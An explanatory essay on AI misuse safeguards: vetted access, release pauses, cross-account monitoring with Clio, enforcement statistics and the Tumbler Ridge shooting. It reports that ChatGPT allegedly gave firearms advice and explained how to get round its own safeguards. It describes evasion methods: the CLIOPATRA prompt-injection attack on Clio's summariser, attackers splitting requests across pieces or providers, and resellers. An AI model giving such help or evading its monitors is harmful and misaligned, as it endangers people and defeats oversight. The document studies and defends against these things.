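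Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026 individual members with trusted access have had to log in with a cryptographic key held on a physical device, so a thief can't get into a verified account with a stolen password alone. Members who don't comply return to ordinary access. OpenAI also checks members' government identity documents, monitors their use and requires them to attest that it is legal.

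Biologists face a similar problem, since an answer about how a virus spreads can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that vetted life-science organisations could apply for a less restricted version, which would answer dual-use questions in detail but still refuse to help make a weapon.

### Pausing releases until the filters improve

A company can also withhold a new model from the general public. Amodei (2026) set out several steps of this kind on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

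A filter that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for its successor. If the new model gives attackers more effective help, each harmful request the filter misses does more damage, even if the filter misses no more of them than before.

This pause is separate from the training delay that drew most of the headlines. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic also put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The training delay is provisionally set to end in January, while the end of the release pause depends on the quality of the filters.

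A company that pauses a model's general release can still use the model itself. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model heavily for coding and generating data. An analyst told Axios that a company that held back releases but kept using its best models internally would probably pull ahead of its rivals. Amodei's November essay partly answers this, since he says Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

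### Cost, privacy and unequal access

These limits most hinder people with legitimate work to do. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being stopped by Claude's new cyber blocks in April. He points out that AI agents greatly speed up the work of red teams, the specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses, but Anthropic was offering its strongest model only to organisations it had chosen. Criminals can avoid waiting for approval by using stolen access or a downloaded model.

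Anthropic says it is working to reduce wrongful blocks on secure programming. The organisations it selected for early access to Mythos found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from strong models, but weaker evidence for keeping the group small, since a larger group might have found more.

A limit can also harm users in ways they don't notice. ITPro reported that Fable 5 would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for high-risk queries. Days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that Anthropic was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests. Secrecy gives attackers less information, but an engineer who unknowingly gets a weaker model's answer may conclude that her code is safe because the model found no flaw.

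The privacy objection concerns both identity documents and records of use. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) notes that users had criticised Persona's retention of data and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the checks applied only to a small group whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. The company's help page describes a wider use, including checks when people try to access certain capabilities. Anthropic promises not to train models on the documents, and its contract with Persona restricts what Persona may do with them. These commitments limit misuse by the two companies, but not by someone who breaks into Persona's systems.

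Members of Anthropic's cyber programme must generally let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as members accepting closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. Retention is awkward for security firms, whose conversations may describe unpatched holes in a client's systems. For its Mythos-class models, Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and see a log of who looked at their data. Some can get an exemption from retention.

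Access also tends to favour large institutions. Even a skilled independent tester can't join Anthropic's Red Team tier, and a small hospital may have neither the money nor the staff to use such a model. OpenAI accepts individuals in both of its tiers and lets approved security companies build its cyber models into products for their clients. In September 2026, it also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The money should help the hospital more than the independent tester, who still needs OpenAI's approval.

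A customer may sometimes need the government's approval too. In June, OpenAI described government selection of its customers as a temporary step towards wider release and said it should not become the long-term default.

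## Monitoring use across conversations and accounts

A company that lets vetted customers past its filters has to check afterwards how they use that access, which requires stored records. It needs records of ordinary accounts too, because a filter that scores one exchange at a time can't detect misuse spread over many. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a large group of accounts that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they showed that someone was running automated accounts to produce spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

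One person's requests can form a pattern. A man who asks how to find someone's new address may have legal papers to deliver. But if he also asked last week how to read a former partner's messages, he may be stalking her. Software that processes the account's logs can connect the two requests, though often only after the model has answered both.

### From stored logs to a human reviewer

A company can scan all its logs or only a sample. If it samples 1% of conversations, it has about a 26% chance of picking at least one abusive conversation from an account with 30 of them, and an almost 100% chance from an account with 3,000. Sampling therefore works for finding large operations, but at this rate it would miss a single dangerous request 99% of the time.

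Software then condenses the logs by summarising each conversation. It can also group similar summaries so that a reviewer examines one group instead of thousands of near-copies. Kelley and colleagues recount, for example, that in 2023 a single viral meme brought the child-safety clearinghouse NCMEC a million reports in one day, which only automated clustering made manageable.

The company can also combine the flags on each account into a score. To find out which behaviour matters most, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the riskiest users stood out by how they orchestrated the work and no longer by their technical skill. Anthropic extended its probes to detect the high-risk behaviour it had found.

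People review the cases that remain. At OpenAI, a reviewer can dismiss a case, find a violation or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. If the violation merits a ban, the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Cases can also start with a report from a user or an outsider, which may reveal harm that left no suspicious trace in the logs.

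### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose one account in 10,000 is abusive, and each flag is three times as likely to come from an abusive account as from a harmless one. The odds of abuse start at 1 to 9,999, and every independent flag multiplies them by three:

odds after n flags = 3ⁿ / 9,999

| Flags | Probability that the account is abusive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 40% |
| 10 | 86% |
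| 12 | 98% |

A weak signal of abuse can become strong evidence if it recurs often enough. An account with five flags is still almost certainly harmless, but one with ten is probably abusive.

This calculation ignores the messages that the filter did not flag. Even harmless accounts collect more flags when they send more messages. If the filter flags 3% of an abusive account's messages and 1% of a harmless account's, each unflagged message lowers the odds that an account is abusive by about 2%. An account with ten flags in 500 messages then has only about a 0.03% chance of being abusive.

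Flags are not independent, because one harmless cause can produce many of them. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Someone who plays every week could get ten flags from this one mistake, and the later flags would add almost no evidence of misuse beyond the first.

Some harmless users will also always look like abusers to the filter. Suppose that for every abusive account there are ten belonging to people such as crime novelists and security teachers, whose work triggers the filter as often as abuse does. However many flags an account collects, the probability that it is abusive can't rise above one in eleven, or about 9%. The company then needs a different kind of evidence, such as a payment card already linked to fraud.

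Linking accounts lets a company combine the evidence from them. Two flags on one account imply only about a 0.09% probability of misuse, but if one person controls five such accounts, the ten flags together raise it to 86%. A company might link accounts through shared payment details, devices or internet addresses, or through what the users write. A wrong link can do serious damage. For example, everyone in a student residence may share an internet address with one fraudster.

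### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, was an early published method for finding patterns across conversations without deciding in advance what to look for. Claude first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Another model then converts each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning.

Clio then groups the vectors using k-means clustering. It chooses k centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Claude gives each group a title and a short description, and arranges the groups under broader headings. In a run on public data, Clio placed a request for a caption about video marketing in a group on social media captions, under a broader heading on digital marketing.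 Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- Claude leaves private details out of each conversation's summary.
- The software discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
- Claude leaves private details out of each group's description.
- A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.

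Anthropic tested these layers on 5,000 conversations, counting information as private if it could identify a person or a small group. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. A Claude model checked for private information, so it might have missed the same things as the models whose output it was checking. It had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

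To measure accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped them without access to the topics and then matched each group to the closest topic. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, it placed 84% correctly.

That drop matters because monitoring mostly targets harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of it to the test itself, since Claude was reluctant to write harmful examples and some topics overlapped. Their check on real conversations was more encouraging. Human reviewers judged 98 of 100 summaries accurate for conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and 93 of 100 for randomly chosen ones.

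### Using Clio to find abuse

When Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, it drops two of its privacy layers, the minimum group size and the final check for private information. A small number of authorised staff can also trace results back to individual accounts. The company does this because hiding small groups would also hide small groups of abusers.

The prompt for summarising conversations, as reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), tells the model to leave out names and contact details, but adds that "specificity around potentially harmful conversations is necessary for effective monitoring".

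With Clio, Anthropic found a network of accounts that used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some of the abusive requests were worded too differently for a search for identical text to catch, but Clio grouped them because their meanings were similar. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them, and Anthropic said that it did not punish anyone automatically based only on a Clio group.

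Clio can also reveal mistakes in other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups. Where they differed, the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. These comparisons treat Claude's ratings as correct, so they can't reveal errors that Claude shares with the classifiers.

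Clio is poorly suited to finding rare events. A single attempt to plan a poisoning may not resemble anything else in the sample, in which case no group forms around it. Clio also can't establish what a user intends or what they do after the conversation ends.

### What has followed Clio

Anthropic soon also used Clio to study ordinary use. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used it to match millions of Claude conversations to occupational tasks. The company later renamed Clio Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design their own studies with the tool: Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models. Each received results based on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic excluded business customers and reviewed every group of conversations by hand before sharing it.

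Wider access makes the privacy layers more important, but an attack has shown that they can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. They planted extra conversations that resembled the target's conversation, so that Clio would group them with it. They hid instructions in the planted text telling the summarising model to reveal the target's details. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases, and they were almost always right when they found a match.

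Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how feasible the attack would be. It was exploring better filtering and tighter limits on access. An outside audit of the 2026 pilot failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider that a researcher, or someone a researcher knows, could plant conversations before a study begins. This attack would be harder on the live service, because Anthropic takes a random sample from a huge number of conversations, and the sample would have to include both the target's conversation and enough of the planted ones. That might take millions of planted conversations, though Annamalai and colleagues point to claims that malicious actors already operate on that scale.

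Google Research has tried to replace Clio's layers with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Let x and x′ be two collections that differ by one conversation, M the process that summarises them, and E any set of possible results. The guarantee is

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

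Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, including someone's conversation can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the group centres, group sizes and keyword counts. Each conversation can contribute at most five keywords from a fixed list, and the model that writes a group's description receives only the most common ones, so an instruction hidden in a conversation can't reach that model directly. But the method loses detail, and its guarantee is weaker for someone with many conversations in the data. It also can't replace Clio for enforcement, because its results barely depend on any one conversation and so can't identify the account behind it.

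### Cases from the threat reports

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 targets, including major technology companies. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports that the attacks needed little human involvement. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms and divided the attack into pieces that looked like routine technical work. A filter that checked each piece separately would have been unlikely to block it.

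Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the following ten days it mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a suspected Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Relying this heavily on one hosted model makes attackers faster, but it also gives the developer an unusually full record of their activity.

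In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, stole one victim's keys to AI services. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the requests came through a real customer's account, checking who held the account would not have revealed the thieves.

Delayed review is probably too slow to stop some of these crimes. One breach went from first access to bulk theft in hours, so a review the next morning could have stopped only later attacks. Anthropic says that in each case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with authorities and other companies.

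Threat reports describe misuse that monitoring caught, so they don't show how much it missed. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and they cover a tiny fraction of the 11.4 million accounts that its *System Trust and Reporting* says it banned in the first half of 2026. Only one case in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it was a case of distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Stronger filters and restricted access may explain this, but Anthropic may also have failed to detect other abuse of those models.

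### What monitoring cannot see

Some business customers have agreements that the developer will not keep their conversations. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio, even when it is investigating abuse. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer has no stored history to search for patterns later.

Users can also divide their work among several companies. If the user with ten flags had split their requests evenly between two companies, each would have found five flags and estimated a 2.4% chance of abuse, instead of 86%. Companies could recover some of the lost evidence by sharing it, but they would have to exchange information about many people who had done nothing wrong.

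Resellers hide users differently, by buying or stealing access to a model and selling it on, so one account may carry requests from hundreds of unrelated people. A fraudster's messages are mixed with those of students and programmers, and the account's score doesn't reflect any one user's behavior. If the developer bans the account, the fraudster can buy access from another reseller.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It said attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). When people run a downloaded model, its developer doesn't receive their requests and so has no logs to examine.

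Victims may still be able to detect such attacks on their own networks. The NCSC says current tools are noisy and therefore easy to spot, but warns that future ones may be stealthier.

### Privacy and how long companies keep data

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans. Monitoring exposes some of this to strangers, and most of the people affected may be innocent. In the worked example, a company that reviewed every account with exactly five flags would examine about 41 harmless accounts for each abusive one. Waiting for ten flags would spare nearly all harmless users from review, but would give abusers more time before their accounts were examined.

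OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access and must keep what they learn confidential. Anthropic says that employees using Clio to study general patterns cannot access raw conversations and never analyse an individual customer's behaviour. These limits don't apply to enforcement, where authorised staff may read conversations that the company's systems have flagged. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like Clio could threaten civil liberties in the wrong hands. They say that Anthropic restricts access to Clio and that the tool does not support analysis by location.

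Keeping the data is risky even when staff access to it is limited, because hackers might steal it and governments can demand it. Anthropic's transparency page says that legal requests may cover the content of conversations as well as account records.

Retention periods depend partly on the user's choices. Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that in 2025 Anthropic extended retention to five years for users who don't opt out of having their data used for training. The usual period for those who opt out remained 30 days. A short period protects a user whose account is later hacked, but it also limits what monitoring can find. If an abuser sends suspicious requests two months apart and the company deletes each one after 30 days, its logs will never contain more than one of them.

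## Enforcement: warnings, bans, appeals and reports to the police

Once reviewers confirm a violation, the company decides how to respond. The mildest measures don't affect the user's account. OpenAI, for example, can stop a user from sharing a particular item or hide a customised version of ChatGPT from its public store. Stronger measures apply to the account itself, and in a few cases the company also contacts someone else, such as a parent or the police.

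### From a warning to a ban

Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. For businesses that reach Claude through the API, it bases warnings on how much violating behaviour it detects across the whole account. The operator of the small-shop writing assistant could therefore get a warning because one fraudster sent many violating prompts, and would have to work out which customer was responsible. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity. A hold affects even members whose own accounts are in good standing, though they can ask for a review.

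A ban closes the user's account. Anthropic lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. A person can therefore be banned without asking Claude for anything harmful. A severe violation can also lead to a ban on a first offence. OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to assist violence, and it aims to revoke access as soon as it finds an offence that merits a ban.

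Anthropic and OpenAI each judge appeals against their own bans. To appeal, a Claude user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team looks at the case again. ChatGPT users contact OpenAI by email or through its support service. OpenAI says only that it "may" tell users the details and reasons for a sanction, so some may have to appeal without knowing why they were sanctioned. OpenAI may reassess the case in light of new information, and it reverses the sanction if the appeal succeeds.

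For someone who relies on the model for work, a slow answer to an appeal can be nearly as bad as a rejection. Anthropic tells banned users that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email. Neither company promises an answer by a particular date. Anthropic lets banned users of its consumer plans log in to export their data, but may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

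### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the numbers of bans and appeals for the second half of 2024, and the company has since published figures for three more half-years. The two percentages in the table are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
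| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and appeals rose by about the same factor. Successful appeals rose about 25-fold, so the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled.

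Only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal, so the 10.6% is not the rate of wrongful bans. The people who appeal are probably not typical of everyone who is banned. A paying subscriber who did nothing wrong has much more reason to appeal than a spammer who loses one of a thousand automated accounts. But some wrongly banned people will give up or open an account with a competitor instead.

Anthropic's 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37% of all bans, which would be its error rate if every ban that wasn't appealed was correct. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The true number could fall outside this range, because reviewers can reject a justified appeal or forgive a real violation.

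Anthropic gives no reason for the rise in bans. In its first two sets of figures, it mentioned only violations of its usage policy. It now also names its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported regions policy, but that change can't be the main cause, because Anthropic already used the broader wording when it reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. A wave of automated accounts or a crackdown on users in unsupported countries could explain the increase. But the company doesn't break the total down by rule, so the figure can't show whether more people are misusing Claude, detection has improved, or more innocent users are losing their accounts. The jump in successful appeals is some reason to worry that more innocent users are being banned.

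OpenAI's transparency page describes its sanctions and appeals but doesn't give the number of either. The European Union's Digital Services Act might eventually make companies easier to compare, because it requires online services to report their content moderation in a standard format. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only those features of Claude's website and app that fall within the Act, so it covers different months and a narrower range of activity than the half-yearly figures. Anthropic also says that the official template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.

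### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Under US law, a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026.

| How Anthropic found the material | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching against known images | 12,614 | 83.7% |
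| Classifier for new images | 2,018 | 13.4% |
| Other child exploitation | 193 | 1.3% |
| No type given | 254 | 1.7% |

The third row covers grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a minor. The last row is the difference between Anthropic's total and the sum of the three types it lists. Anthropic doesn't explain this difference.

Anthropic's earlier figures were 421 for the second half of 2024, 613 for the first half of 2025 and 5,005 for the second half. These count pieces of content instead of reports, and one report can contain several pieces, so they can't be compared exactly with the 2026 total, but the growth is clear. Anthropic mentioned only hash matching when it published the 613 figure and had added classifiers when it published the 5,005 figure. Yet in 2026 the classifier accounted for only about one report in seven, and most of the material Anthropic reports is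 still material that investigators already know about.

Child-safety cases can't explain the rise in bans, because there were about 750 bans for every report to NCMEC.

When an image matches a known illegal one, reviewers have little to decide, and the law specifies where the company should send the report. Threats of violence are much harder to handle because the evidence is usually only conversation, which could be fiction, anger or a plan, and the company has to set its own criteria for calling the police. OpenAI's criteria came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

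### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the town. According to one of the later lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers then had to decide whether Van Rootselaar had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police.

OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quotes the company's published rule at the time of the shooting, under which it might contact the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government, writing that the company "did not identify credible and imminent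 planning" from what it could see in June 2025.

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before killing herself. News and Sentinel's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports 27 wounded.

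OpenAI found the second account only after the authorities released her name. It gave the police information about both accounts and, within two weeks of the attack, publicly confirmed that its staff had considered a referral in 2025.

### The conversations

Much of what the public knows about the conversations comes from people suing OpenAI. The News International's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter plan attack and avoid detection, lawsuit alleges* (2026) reports their claim that Van Rootselaar exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, gave advice on firearms and on killing as many people as possible, and wrote a mock news story and a Wikipedia entry based on her wish to kill. They also allege that after the ban it advised her on how to avoid being caught again.

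OpenAI accuses the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company says ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI replies that after repeated cautious answers the user complained about the new versions and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

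Both versions may be accurate, since nearly 29,000 messages could include 1,800 refusals and many harmful answers. The refusals show that the model's training often worked, but they also show that one person repeatedly asked for violent material. A monitoring system that counted refusals for each user, across both of her accounts, would have given OpenAI a strong reason to send her case back to a reviewer.

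### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. O'Leary's letter, sent two days later, describes what the company had changed and what it promised to do next.

The main change was that reviewers can refer a user to the police without finding that the user has discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, because someone who intends violence may never mention them to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

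That concession is striking because the attack came about eight months after the ban. Reviewers in June 2025 could have been right that nothing was imminent, since a test of imminence will inevitably miss people whose plans develop slowly. OpenAI still describes its test as "imminent and credible" risk. If it would now refer an account eight months before an attack, it must be interpreting "imminent" very loosely, and outsiders can't tell from the wording alone which accounts it would refer.

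O'Leary says that OpenAI had been revising its criteria over the previous several months, so at least some of the work came before the shooting. She doesn't mention any review of accounts that the company had banned while the stricter test applied. A company that lowers its threshold could search its old cases again if it has kept the records.

OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, point distressed users to local helplines, and get better at recognising banned users who return. It committed to periodically reassessing the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence, and to being transparent about its reports to the police, though the letter doesn't give the number of reports it makes.

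In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, as Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reported. Seven families filed suits in a federal court in San Francisco at the end of April. The families are seeking US$1 billion, according to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). On 2 September, 30 more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints. British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September.

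The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. The two sides disagree about who decided in June 2025 not to tell the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*). The September complaints allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, and said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part.

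If the investigators did recommend a referral, a looser written test would not have been enough by itself, because it would also matter who could overrule the people applying it. The plaintiffs plead the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't yet have direct proof.

OpenAI's main legal defence is that it had no duty to warn anyone. A psychotherapist can have such a duty when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI argues that the maker of a chatbot does not. A therapist has a professional relationship with a limited number of patients, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users whom nobody at the company has met. The plaintiffs' best answer is that OpenAI had already singled out this user, since trained staff had read her conversations and discussed whether to call the police.

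OpenAI makes the same argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In that case it also says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to use for Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had at least considered the possibility.

OpenAI has also tried to have the Tumbler Ridge cases dismissed, arguing that a California court is the wrong place to hear them. When the plaintiffs filed their amended complaint on 8 December 2026, the court had not yet ruled on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

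### Who may see the conversations

The same litigation has tested how private a user's conversations are after a shooting. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI then asked the court to keep quotations from the conversations sealed. It cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when companies may disclose their users' communications.

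Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons on 3 December. She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT. She allowed the parties to black out only instructions for making weapons and references to other people. Whether the complete logs will become public is still undecided.

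The point about the Stored Communications Act may matter most to ordinary users. If the Act doesn't cover chatbot conversations, one of the main US limits on disclosing email and private messages doesn't apply to them, and users have to rely more on the company's own promises. The judge did not rule that the Act excludes these conversations, only that OpenAI had failed to make its case.

### Canada's response

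Canadian officials warned OpenAI in February that they would regulate if it didn't change its practices. By late April, the federal government was considering bringing chatbots under its online safety laws, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* published some of the shooter's conversations, including passages in which ChatGPT explained how to get around its own safeguards. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes the federal government's reaction.

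Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that governments should legally require companies to report violent threats, rather than leave these decisions to them. He objects that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. A legal duty would remove the temptation to stay silent to protect the company's image. It could also encourage companies to send the police far too many doubtful cases, if they were penalized for missed threats but not for needless reports.

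### When to call the police

An invented example shows how quickly needless reports can add up. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 accounts that a filter has flagged for violent talk, and ten belong to people who will go on to attack someone. The reviewers report 200 accounts under a strict test, including three of the ten, and 5,000 under a looser test, including eight of the ten.

| | Strict test | Looser test |
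|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 200 | 5,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 3 | 8 |
| Harmless people among them | 197 | 4,992 |
| Future attackers missed | 7 | 2 |

The looser test finds five more attackers and reports 4,795 more harmless people, or 959 for each extra attacker. It is better only if missing an attacker does more than 959 times as much harm as a needless report.

After Tumbler Ridge, many people would accept that ratio, but a report prevents an attack only if the police can act on it. If they could stop one in ten of the attackers reported to them, there would be about 9,590 needless reports for each attack prevented. Many weak reports would also make the police slower to notice the strong ones.

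A needless report to the police can do harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone already in a mental health crisis. Detectives may question a novelist about a fictional murder. People frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop describing them to a chatbot, which then can't suggest that they get help. OpenAI's reviewers see only a conversation. O'Leary cites the privacy of the "vast majority" who use OpenAI's products responsibly as a reason for restraint.

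The case for a lower threshold is that the police may know things the company doesn't. The authorities had been in contact with Van Rootselaar several times before the shooting and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. OpenAI has given no sign that it knew this in June 2025. An officer who received a report about her chats could have connected it to that history, while the same report about someone with no record might have led only to a database search.

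But that history also weakens the claim that a referral would have prevented the attack, because the authorities already had reasons to be concerned about her and eight people still died. The chats would have added evidence that she was thinking about guns and mass violence. That might have changed how the police responded, but nobody can know whether it would have been enough to stop her.

A company could reduce the harm from mistaken reports by giving the police less information at first. It might pass on a name and a short summary, for example, and release the conversations only if officers find other grounds for concern. That would protect the novelist's drafts better than handing over everything at once, though the police would still have the novelist's name.

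### New accounts after a ban

A ban applies to an account, so a dangerous person can return with a new one. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who come back, including those it had banned for violent activity, but the system failed to recognise Van Rootselaar.

Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone else alerts the user that the company has noticed, which gives them a reason to be more careful. The company also loses the account it was watching, and nobody who could check on the person knows there is a problem. Leaving the account open under close watch would avoid this, but the company would then be knowingly serving someone it believed might be planning violence. The obvious solution is to report the user to the police at the time of the ban, which is another argument for a lower reporting threshold in violent cases than in others.

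Stricter identity checks would make it harder for banned users to return, but would require documents from everyone who opens an account. O'Leary promised a narrower approach in which OpenAI focuses on finding the highest-risk offenders who return. This makes sense because a returning attacker may kill people, whereas a returning spammer costs the company money. But the approach doesn't address users who move to another company's chatbot, as Van Rootselaar said she would.

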